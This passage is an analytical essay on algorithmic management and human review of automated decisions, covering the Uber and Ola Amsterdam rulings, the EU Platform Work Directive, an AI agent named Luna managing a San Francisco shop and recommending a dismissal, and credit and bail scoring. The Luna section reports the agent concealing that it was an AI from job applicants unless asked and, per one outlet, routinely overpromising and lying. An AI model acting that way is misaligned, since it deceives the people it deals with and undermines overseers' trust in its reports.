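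Before the software, workers could sort out some of this by talking to a manager. The first crew member missed those conversations because he now had much less contact with managers and other workers. Lee and colleagues cite research on frontline supervisors who must answer for the results of algorithmic management but can neither fully understand nor contest them. Even a worker who reaches a supervisor may therefore be complaining to someone with no power over the schedule.

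### The reviewers in Kraków

Employers often reply that a person checks the serious decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered how substantial that check must be in a set of cases about Uber and its competitor Ola. Drivers, many of them from the United Kingdom, had sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, to find out how the companies' software used their data. Part of the dispute was about whether the companies had made any decisions by computer alone, which European data protection law restricts.

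Uber had deactivated several drivers for alleged fraud. According to the law firm De Clercq, the company told the lower court that software only picked up signs of possible fraud. Uber said a specialised team then investigated, and two of its members had to agree before anyone lost an account. In March 2021 the lower court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention.

The appeal court disagreed on 4 April 2023. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, Uber claimed that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but had not shown that this was much more than a purely symbolic act. Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side, and there was no example of the team using a conversation with a driver after a temporary block to decide whether to make it permanent. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers access to the personal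 data behind the decisions so that they could check its accuracy.

The lower court had relied on a description of the procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence of what the reviewers did. A second reviewer's signature adds little if both reviewers look at the same flagged trips on the same screen and neither calls the driver, because they will tend to miss the same innocent explanations. If each reviewer instead caught half of the software's false accusations independently, the two together would catch three-quarters. Uber might have persuaded the appeal court with records of drivers whom the team had cleared after talking to them.

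The barristers' chambers Fountain Court, one of whose members worked on the case, describes three linked judgments. The other two covered more than dismissal. WageIndicator reports that Ola's drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys. According to *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*, from the University of Amsterdam's information law institute (IViR), the court recognised the workers' right to meaningful information about the logic of automated systems, including those used to match drivers with passengers and to set prices. The EU agency Eurofound notes that the court also refused to let the companies withhold relevant information as a trade secret.

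These judgments gave drivers only information. A driver who learns how the matching works can argue about it but can't make the company change it. Even getting the information took further litigation. In October 2023, a court found that Uber hadn't complied in the case of two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

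In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making, after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board.

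### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The drivers in these cases had to rely on a general law about personal data. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, deals specifically with algorithmic management. It covers systems that "take or support" decisions significantly affecting workers, so a company can't avoid it by calling its software a support tool. These decisions include those about workers' assignments, pay, working time and accounts.

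Platforms must tell workers, by their first working day, that they use such systems and what the main parameters are. They must also explain how much each parameter counts, how a worker's behaviour affects the result, and on what grounds the company may suspend an account or refuse payment. They must update workers before making changes that affect working conditions. Dana would then know whether refusing a trip counts against her, and wouldn't need to guess between 1 in 100 and zero.

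At least every two years, platforms must evaluate, with workers' representatives, how individual decisions have affected workers. The people who oversee the systems must have the training and authority to override them, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Without this protection, reviewers who feared for their jobs would have a reason to approve whatever the software proposed. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination or infringements of workers' rights, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

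Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system makes or supports, and can discuss it with a contact person who has the authority the role requires. They must receive written reasons for suspensions, terminations and refused payments. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account or contract, or any other decision of "equivalent detriment".

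The directive also makes it easier for drivers to claim that they are employees. If facts indicate direction and control, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. The way software manages drivers can be one of those facts. When an Amsterdam court ruled that Uber drivers were employees, its reasons included algorithmic management and the disciplining effect of ratings, according to Eurofound. Uber appealed, and in March 2025 the appeal court was still asking for clarification.

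As an employee, Dana still has to follow the app's instructions. In Simon's model, an employee is someone who lets the employer choose the task. The presumption means a company that commands its drivers has to accept an employer's duties, such as paying the minimum wage. It also gives platforms a motive to present instructions as offers, and to make those offers easier to refuse if they want courts to believe them.

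A chain that uses software only for its own staff rota isn't a digital labour platform under the directive. The directive would therefore give none of these rights to Ana or to a European counterpart of the crew whose colleague was always at the bar.

### Four states out of 27

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, a Hungarian report that draws on the same research. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already complied with parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had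 laws that give platform workers employment status.

Just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, not counting Lithuania, hadn't published even a draft. Germany and Denmark were among them. France's labour minister had said that France would be late. Germany's upper house of parliament had pressed the government for a bill, and wanted food delivery platforms to employ their riders directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, agree that a ban on subcontracted labour would help. When a subcontractor employs the riders, the company whose app directs them isn't the one that owes them wages. The directive requires states to give such workers the same protection as others, but lets the states decide much of how to do it.

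The delay matters because a directive mainly binds governments, so a driver generally can't sue a private company under it alone. In most of the EU, drivers still have to rely on data protection law, which applies directly, and on their own country's labour law. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

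### Does a human decision on dismissal change the working day?

The directive requires a person to decide on suspension or termination, but this rule doesn't stop software from sending Dana to her next passenger. The parts of the directive that apply to daily direction are weaker.

| Duty on the platform | Assigning the next trip | Suspending or closing an account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell workers the main parameters in advance | Yes | Yes, and the grounds |
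| Explain a decision if a worker asks | Yes | Yes |
| Give written reasons | Not usually | Yes |
| Evaluate the effects at least every two years | Yes | Yes |
| Have a human being take the decision | No | Yes |

EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, explains that platforms also may not use automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on platform workers or endangers their health. This could be the most important limit on daily direction, because it applies even if a system never suspends anyone. But courts will have to decide how much pressure is undue, and a driver will find undue pressure harder to prove than a missing signature.

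Penalties short of suspension are the obvious gap. Suppose Dana usually gets 20 trips a day at €8 each. After she declines several, the program ranks her lower and she gets 15. Her daily earnings fall from €160 to €120, and over four weeks she loses as much as she would in a week's suspension. A lawyer could argue that lowering her rank was a decision of equivalent detriment, which a human should have made. But Dana would first have to notice that she was getting fewer trips, which is difficult because the missing ones never appear on her phone.

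Some drivers want courts to treat assigning work as a decision in itself. In a collective claim published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website, the foundation WIE International alleges that Uber breaks data protection law when it assigns trips and sets drivers' pay without human involvement. If the claim succeeds, the law will distinguish much less between directing drivers and dismissing them.

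Requiring human approval for each trip would achieve little, though. If an app arranges 10,000 trips an hour and a reviewer needs one minute for each, the company would need about 167 people reviewing without a break, and passengers would have to wait for them. The company would be tempted to allow only a few seconds per trip, and approval would soon be as symbolic as in Kraków. Drivers would probably gain more from being able to decline trips without a penalty and from having a say in the matching rules. The directive gives them some say, since platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, but platforms don't need the representatives' agreement.

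Allowing only people to dismiss drivers can still affect the working day, because fear of deactivation is a large part of what makes a trip hard to refuse. The size of the effect depends on the rule the human reviewer applies. If company policy is to dismiss anyone who declines more than one trip in five, a reviewer can talk to a driver, confirm that she declined one in four, and dismiss her, so each offer is nearly as binding as before. If the reviewer can also take into account that some of those passengers were drunk and threatening, the driver has more freedom to turn down the next one, as long as she knows about this discretion when the offer appears.

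## An AI store manager and the dismissal of an employee

In the Uber cases, the courts asked whether people had added anything to a decision that software had already made. When Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, dismissed an employee in the summer of 2026, the company behind it announced that an AI had made the decision, though the company's researchers had contributed a good deal. The shop's manager, Luna, is an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. An agent is a language model with tools, such as email and a bank card, that it can use over many steps without a person approving each one.

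### What Luna could do

Andon Labs, the startup that developed Luna, tests AI agents by having them run real businesses. It was Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, in which an agent ran a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, lost money and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes below cost. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company signed a three-year lease for Andon Market and told Luna to set up a shop there and run it profitably, with a $100,000 budget, a company payment card and internet access. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. The shop opened on 1 April 2026, and Luna ran it through security cameras, email and phone.

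Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. Luna said this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would put off good applicants. An applicant who didn't ask could have come close to agreeing to take orders from an AI without knowing it.

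In *On Running a Real Business*, posted about two weeks after the shop opened, Luna listed what it controlled, including the bank account, purchasing, hiring and scheduling. It said that it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards that week and changed employees' schedules, all without prior approval. It referred broken tools and questions about strategy to "the Board", evidently people at Andon Labs. The post is weak evidence of who really controlled the shop, because a language model wrote it in reply to sceptical comments on a web forum. Moneywise, a personal finance site, reports that Luna had "routinely overpromised" and lied.

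According to the same post, Luna could "technically" fire employees but would try to work with them first. But Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employed the staff itself, guaranteed their pay, and had promised at the launch that nobody's livelihood depended "on an AI's judgment alone", adding, "For now." This promise to keep a human in the loop seems at odds with Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on its investor's website, where the company calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage".

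Luna's day-to-day management was erratic. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask for someone to come in. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess hospital in Boston, tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop wasn't authorised to take cash or card payments, whereas most human managers who go home ill leave someone who is. The sale took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

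### Seventeen late arrivals in 23 shifts

Andon Labs published its account of the dismissal on 14 August 2026. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported it in TIME the same day. The dismissal may have happened in July, according to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a newsletter commentary on TIME's report. The fullest sequence of events comes from the Japanese technology site TechFeed, in its summary of an article in The Decoder.

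Six days before hiring, Luna wrote an employee handbook which said that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and continued lateness to dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Someone late that often will usually reach a third late arrival by about the fourth shift, so a program that simply counted late arrivals would have flagged the problem almost at once. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. The employee had also bought personal snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

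By then the handbook was no longer in Luna's working memory. A language model works from the text in that memory, so a rule in a saved file has no effect until something makes the agent look for it.

Accounts differ on whether Luna had acted on the lateness. The Next Web and Ynet News' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describe months of escalating warnings and additional training. But TechFeed reports that Luna and Mona, an agent that manages a café for Andon Labs in Stockholm, had let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. That figure comes from an earlier instalment of Andon Labs' research, so it may cover a period before the warnings began.

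Andon Labs eventually intervened. According to TechFeed, it told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and the grounds for dismissal. According to The Next Web, it made a less leading request, asking Luna to find its own rules and then assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna found the rules and proposed a spoken warning, which Ynet News calls a formal warning. A researcher then pointed out that the employee had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the whole record and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative.

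People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires (2026), an online magazine whose reporters visited the shop, Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, which meant it should come from a human.

| Step | Luna | People at Andon Labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the rule | Wrote the handbook | |
| Keeping track | Recorded 6 late arrivals out of 17 | |
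| Raising the question | | Told Luna to find the rules and review the case |
| First proposal | A warning | |
| Correcting the record | | Pointed out the earlier written warning |
| Second proposal | Dismissal, or a final warning and two more weeks | |
| Final decision | | Reviewed the proposal and chose dismissal |
| Telling the employee | Advised a conversation | Carried out the dismissal |

LobsterBlog claims that Luna recommended dismissal only after the manager had made clear that this was the desired outcome. The other accounts don't support that. They describe a researcher supplying a true and relevant fact, as a good colleague would for a human manager who had missed it.

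### Who decided

Andon Labs called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. In the same post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), it admitted that it had needed to remind Luna to act. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop other than marketing Andon Labs. The company gets more attention when an AI fires someone than it would from an ordinary dismissal for frequent lateness. But the details that weaken its claim come largely from its own account, which is a reason to believe them.

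As the employer, Andon Labs clearly had formal authority over the dismissal. In Aghion and Tirole's model, Luna would still have had real authority if the company had approved its proposal without knowing much about the case. But the researcher knew about the lateness, the handbook and the written warning, and at first knew more than Luna was using, so Luna had almost no real authority over the dismissal. It had far more over the tinned seafood, because nobody else was checking that decision.

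The model does not settle what Andon Labs would have done if Luna had stuck to a warning. According to Ynet News, the company says it intervenes only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision, and it designed its oversight to let the agent show what it could do. Luna's second answer led to the employee's dismissal if the company would have accepted a warning, but it was a formality if the researchers would have kept raising facts until Luna recommended dismissal.

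Anyone who can ask an AI agent the same question more than once has some control over the answer. Suppose an agent recommends dismissal one time in five when given a particular employee's record. A manager who asks up to five times, in a new session each time, and stops at the first recommendation to dismiss will get one about 67 per cent of the time. Nothing suggests that Andon Labs did this, but an employee who hears that "the AI recommended it" has good reason to ask how many times the company consulted the AI and what it told the AI in between.

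Human approval may have been a formality in Kraków, but in San Francisco people had real control over the outcome, and the AI's decision was closer to a formality.

Luna's instructions to the staff were formally orders, but in practice they were little more than requests. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". He wasn't upset about the dismissal, because he had found his colleague unreliable. He was more worried that the shop wasn't making money. Ynet News reports that employees found reporting to an algorithmic boss "nauseating" and "disgusting". Both accounts can be true, since an undemanding boss can still be unpleasant to work for.

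Luna's leniency makes it harder to say that Luna was in charge. If Luna had authority over attendance, letting 11 late arrivals pass looks like a manager choosing not to enforce a rule, and the employee could reasonably have relied on that. According to LobsterBlog, Luna told late employees "no worries" each time. If Luna didn't have that authority, its warnings carried no more weight than its tolerance. Andon Labs treated the tolerance as a malfunction but the recommendation to dismiss as a decision by the boss. Luna also wrote the employee handbook, which weakens any argument by the company that the handbook was the real authority and Luna had failed to follow it.

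### The same case with other models

Andon Labs also replayed the case with seven AI models, three times each, according to TechFeed. Four recommended dismissal every time, while GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The more capable models recommended it more consistently. Someone on X predicted that GPT-4o, an older model with a reputation for flattering its users, wouldn't fire the employee. Andon Labs then tested that model too, and it recommended dismissal in 20 per cent of runs.

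Three runs per model is a very small sample. A model that recommends dismissal 70 per cent of the time would do so in all three runs about a third of the time. Still, chance alone probably doesn't explain why some models always recommended dismissal and one never did.

If so, whoever chooses the model has a large influence on who keeps their job. A firm could switch models and become much quicker to dismiss people, without changing its handbook or telling the staff. It isn't clear which model managed Andon Market at the time, since The Next Web says Claude Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed says Claude Opus 4.8.

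The models agreed more about hiring a replacement. The applicant had several weaknesses, including frequent job changes, but the models recommended hiring in all 21 replays and treated the job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of the previous employee's behavior, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna couldn't reach any of the referees, but it still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. Andon Labs then required at least one confirmed reference, and the applicant didn't get the job.

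Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would have dismissed the late employee much sooner. He doesn't expect the leniency to last, because companies are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly. In a remark to TIME quoted by LobsterBlog, he said that if such models can also fire people, the result could be a future humans don't want to live in.

### Whether an AI can hold authority at all

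Suppose Luna had noticed the lateness itself, checked the whole record and made a sound decision without help. Philosophers' accounts of authority differ on whether it would then have had the authority to dismiss someone.

On Raz's service view, an AI might have authority over employees. The test is whether people do better by following the authority, which doesn't have to be human. A shop with three employees needs a rota, and almost any rota will do as long as everyone follows the same one. So Luna could have had some authority over who opened the shop on a given day, except when it had lost the rota. It would have had less authority over time off, because Luna and Mona approved every request, including seven made at less than 48 hours' notice that left the business closed.

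People at Andon Labs had to decide whether to follow Luna on the dismissal. They wouldn't have done better by following its first proposal, which overlooked a written warning they knew about. On the service view, Luna therefore had no authority over the dismissal, but only because it performed badly, and a more reliable agent might have that authority.

Raz also requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself, and an AI agent can't meet this condition by performing well. An employer may owe it to an employee to decide on a dismissal itself, even if the agent would make slightly fewer mistakes. The service view also does little to justify the agent's authority over the employee, who has the most at stake. Unlike a rota, which can help an employee do the job well, a dismissal doesn't help the employee do anything, so it is hard to see how deferring to it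 could serve the employee better.

The accountability view starts from a gap in Raz's test. Suppose Ana would save far more for her old age by following a financial adviser's instructions. She would be foolish to ignore the adviser, but the adviser has no right to demand that she save, or to blame her if she doesn't. Darwall argues that authority includes the standing to make such demands and hold people to them, and that this standing exists only between parties who can be accountable to each other. On this view, an AI that can't be accountable has no standing to demand compliance, however good its judgement is.

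Luna claimed in its post to meet this standard, writing that it owned the outcomes and that "if this store fails, it's my failure". But the shop's balance, which fell from $100,000 to about $61,200 in five months, was Andon Labs' money. Andon Labs could also have faced a claim because Luna let an employee work seven days a week, possibly in breach of California law. Luna afterwards wrote what looks like an admission of fault: "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." A person who admits such a fault can make amends, lose standing with colleagues, or at least remember it, but Luna had lost its own handbook, so there was little assurance that it would remember the lesson.

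Few human shift managers could pay damages either, so answerability can't just mean having money. A shift manager can still be ashamed, explain herself to the person she dismissed, and lose her own job. Perhaps some future agent could do enough of this to count as answerable. The law already holds companies to account, even though they aren't people. Under the accountability view, though, the employee clearly didn't owe punctuality to Luna, only to Andon Labs and perhaps to colleagues who had to cover. On this view, the dismissal was valid because people who could answer for it reviewed it and carried it out. If Luna had just cancelled the employee's door code and stopped the pay, it would have acted without authority, even on the same evidence.

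The philosopher Seth Lazar also thinks good performance is not enough, but for political reasons. In *Automatic Authorities*, he considers computer systems that people use to exercise power over others by shaping what those others may know and have, and what options they will have. He argues that a good purpose and good results don't justify such power unless whoever exercises it also follows proper procedures and is entitled to exercise it.

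The purpose of the dismissal was reasonably sound, since most employers would dismiss someone who was late for three shifts in four. The procedure was harder to justify. The rule was clear, but Luna had ignored it for a long time, and its final recommendation depended on which facts a researcher thought to mention. Luna's authority to decide came from Andon Labs, which had made it the manager to see what would happen. That is a strange basis for power over somebody's job. A defender could reply that employees don't choose their human managers either, and that owners sometimes appoint them for worse reasons. Lazar's demands seem more pressing for a platform that governs millions of drivers than for a shop whose few employees could probably find other retail work.

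According to the delegation view, Luna does not have to meet all these requirements, because an employer can make a program's output binding without the program holding any authority. Drivers must stop at a red light because the state has made a rule about red lights, though nobody thinks the light has authority over them. Aviation regulators made collision warnings binding in the same way. The labour lawyer De Stefano (2025) describes algorithmic systems in similar terms, as amplifying powers that managers already have and embedding them in processes that are hard to scrutinise or contest.

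This view fits the dismissal best. Luna's recommendation had the force Andon Labs gave it, which was enough to start a review but not to dismiss anyone. The view also explains why Luna's instructions were so easy to ignore, since for months the company did nothing to back them up.

But Luna did more than apply rules as a traffic light does. It wrote the handbook, set the hours and chose the staff. When a company delegates that much to a human deputy, people normally say that the deputy has authority. Anyone who holds the delegation view needs a reason to deny that Luna has it too. Darwall's account provides one, because on that account a human deputy, unlike Luna, can answer for how she uses her powers.

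Vague delegation can also hurt the people under it. According to Luna's post, the agent could fire people, while Andon Labs said no livelihood depended on the agent's judgement alone. Nobody seems to have settled whether Luna could excuse lateness. A company that relies on this view should at least tell its staff which of the agent's statements they can rely on, and should be bound by the statements it lets the agent make in its name.

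### Following an expert system or weighing what it says

Even if an AI has no right to give orders, people may have good reason to believe what it tells them. Philosophers disagree about how far people should defer to experts. Linda Zagzebski extends Raz's idea from action to belief. She argues that if an authority is more likely than a person to be right, its view should replace that person's own reasons, not just be added to them. Jennifer Lackey argues that experts are better treated as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh along with everything else. She points out that someone who has put aside all their own reasons has no basis for noticing when an expert says something outrageous.

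To see the case for replacement, suppose a system decides 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly, a human reviewer decides 70 correctly, and their mistakes are independent.

| What the reviewer does | Correct decisions out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Follows her own view | 70 |
| Tosses a coin whenever they disagree | 80 |
| Always follows the system | 90 |
| Overrides the system in 7 cases, and is right in 5 of them | 93 |

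The reviewer and the system disagree in 34 cases, and the system is right in 27 of them. A reviewer who gives her own opinion some weight, but can't tell when the system is wrong, will do worse than one who always accepts its decision. She improves on the system only if she can recognise the few cases where it is wrong.

People are most likely to recognise these cases when they know a fact that the system has missed, as the researcher at Andon Labs did. Treating Luna's first proposal as pre-emptive would have meant giving a spoken warning to an employee who had already had a written one. The researcher only had to notice that Luna was judging an incomplete record, which didn't require being a better judge of employees than Luna. Quigley's trained habit, in which people comply unless certain warning signs make them stop and think, would also have worked here if one of the signs was "the recommendation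 ignores something in the file".

Replacement also assumes that there is one expert view to adopt. Luna changed its recommendation within one review, and models given the same record disagreed about it. A manager who defers to AI on dismissals still has to choose a model and decide what to tell it, and those choices may determine the outcome.

The second recommendation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a manager who is unsure whether to dismiss someone tells an agent about an old written warning, and the agent replies that dismissal is now appropriate. The agent may have weighed the warning sensibly, which has some value, but the manager already knew about the warning and would count it twice by treating the agent's answer as a separate reason to dismiss.

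## Credit and bail scores: when a recommendation counts as the decision

Andon Labs credited an AI with a dismissal that people had largely brought about. Companies that sell credit scores have a reason to credit people instead. They can argue that a bank only takes the score into account, so the bank made the decision and they have little to explain to the applicant. In 2023 the EU's highest court rejected that argument for banks that nearly always follow the score. In Kentucky, legislators told judges how to use a score when deciding bail, but the judges often didn't follow those instructions. Both scores come from fairly simple statistics, so the two cases are evidence about banks and courts, but only weak evidence about how people treat present AI.

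### Article 22 and the missing explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Companies may still make automated decisions like these when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented.

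Lawyers had long worried about the word "solely", as Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes. A company might escape the article by having a clerk sign whatever the computer produced. Uber's reviewers in Kraków raised that problem within one company. With credit scores, one company produces the score and another signs off on the result, so each can say the other made the decision.

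SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as that group has. A lender turned down a woman, known in court as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, lost, and appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the score itself counted as a decision.

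In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that somebody will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated this automatically, so the second condition was easily met.

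The bank employee's role was irrelevant to that second step, because the judges were asking about SCHUFA's calculation, not the bank's refusal. The bank's conduct mattered only for the third condition. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies for a loan, a low score leads the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected OQ significantly, regardless of who issued the refusal.

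The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask the bank to explain it, but the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at the score. SCHUFA, which does know, would owe her no explanation because it hadn't decided anything. The loan officer in Lee and colleagues' interviews who couldn't explain a refusal was in the same position as the bank.

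The Court therefore held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Producing such a score is illegal unless an exception applies. Bird & Bird's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the obligations fall on the scoring agency as well as the lender. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German law on scoring provided an exception. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that it did, because the law covers the use of scores but not their production.

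The gap is a good reason to give OQ an explanation but a weaker reason to call the score a decision, since legislators could require agencies to explain their scores. The ruling also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on what its clients do. The same score could be an automated decision at one bank and only information at another, and SCHUFA might not know which.

### How much reliance is enough

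According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site on constitutional law, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. The EU's judges took that finding from the Wiesbaden court and set no percentage of their own. Their ruling requires only that the lender "draws strongly" on the score, but their reasoning uses a stronger phrase, referring to a score that plays "a determining role". A bank that weighs the score together with income and savings might draw strongly on it without giving it a determining role.

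Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for a loan and 200 of them have low scores. The bank refuses 196 of those 200. It lends to 560 of the other 800 and refuses 240 for other reasons. The bank therefore refuses 98 per cent of applicants with low scores, which is the figure that corresponds to the Wiesbaden finding. Overall, its decisions match the scores in only 756 of the 1,000 cases, so measuring total agreement would make the bank look fairly independent.

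Even 98 per cent doesn't prove that the bank relied on the score. If it would have refused 190 of those 200 people anyway because of their incomes, the score changed only six outcomes. Comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off would give better evidence. If the bank refuses 98 per cent of people who score 49 and 30 per cent of people who score 50, and the two groups are otherwise much alike, the score is causing the difference.

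A court could also look for a written rule against lending to anyone who scores below 50, or a rule that employees need a manager's permission to do so. In its defence, the bank could produce files of low scorers who got loans after an employee looked at their payslips. The judgment gives less guidance about a bank that refuses 70 per cent of low scorers, or one that lends to nearly all of them at a higher interest rate.

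If a credit agency keeps its factors and weights secret, a bank employee has little basis for departing from a score. He can check the applicant's payslips, but he can't tell whether the score already reflects them. He may refuse the loan because he can't tell when the score is wrong, even if his employer would be happy for him to disagree with it.

### Changes in Brussels and London

In 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The amendment would let companies rely on the article's exceptions even when a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made a similar complaint.

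Member states' governments seem to have resisted. Their draft of 20 February, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), appears to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Negotiators provisionally agreed the package's AI rules on 7 May, but the data protection part took a different course, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June. The argument has mostly been about when companies may decide automatically, and resolving it wouldn't settle how heavily a bank must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision.

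Britain went further on 5 February 2026, when it replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* counts this change among the most significant divergences from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation whether particular cases count as meaningful involvement, so they can alter the test without a new act.

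Chambers, a guide to law firms, tells employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, and that their involvement must be "active and genuine". A person can have the authority without that involvement. An employee with full authority to lend who spends ten seconds on each file and refuses every low scorer hardly uses that authority. The regulator, the ICO (2026), published draft guidance in March and reported in May that organisations were applying the idea of human involvement inconsistently.

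Failing the British test also matters less. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A lender can usually let a computer decide if it tells applicants, lets them respond and contest the result, and has a person step in when they ask. The limits are tighter for sensitive data, such as health records.

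OQ might have a weaker case in Britain. A bank employee's proper review of her file could count as meaningful human involvement, even if the bank still refused nearly everyone with a low score. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit and doesn't bind British courts, so they would have to settle whether producing the score was also a decision.

### Kentucky's points and the judge on the phone

Kentucky has scored people awaiting trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. The version used in 2011 was a checklist of yes-or-no questions that a court officer could have scored by hand. Most of the questions were about the defendant's criminal record, and others covered the current charge, a verified local address and means of support. Totals ranged from 0 to 24, with 0 to 5 rated low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high.

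The officer interviewed the defendant, added up the points and phoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The defendant wasn't on the call, and the judge might hear the risk level but not the points. The judge then took a few minutes to set bail. Judges often chose money bail, which required the defendant to put up money to leave jail.

The state's prisons and jails had been filling up when House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011. Legislators now recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. Officers had to report the risk level on every call, and judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation. Albright (2025) notes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

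About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been setting bail without money in only 32 per cent. To match what judges were already doing, the legislators would have had to recommend bail without money for scores below 4, but they set the cutoff at 14. The predictions couldn't determine that cutoff, because it depended on how much risk the state should accept. The recommendation therefore combined a forecast with a policy, and a judge might accept the forecast but dislike the policy.

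### How far the judges moved

The judges changed their decisions much less than the legislators had asked. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that releases before trial rose by 4 percentage points, but could have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendation. The median judge overruled it about two-thirds of the time. Megan Stevenson's original study compared trends before and after the reform, so it measured the effect of everything that changed with the law. The bill, about 150 pages long, also had police issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences.

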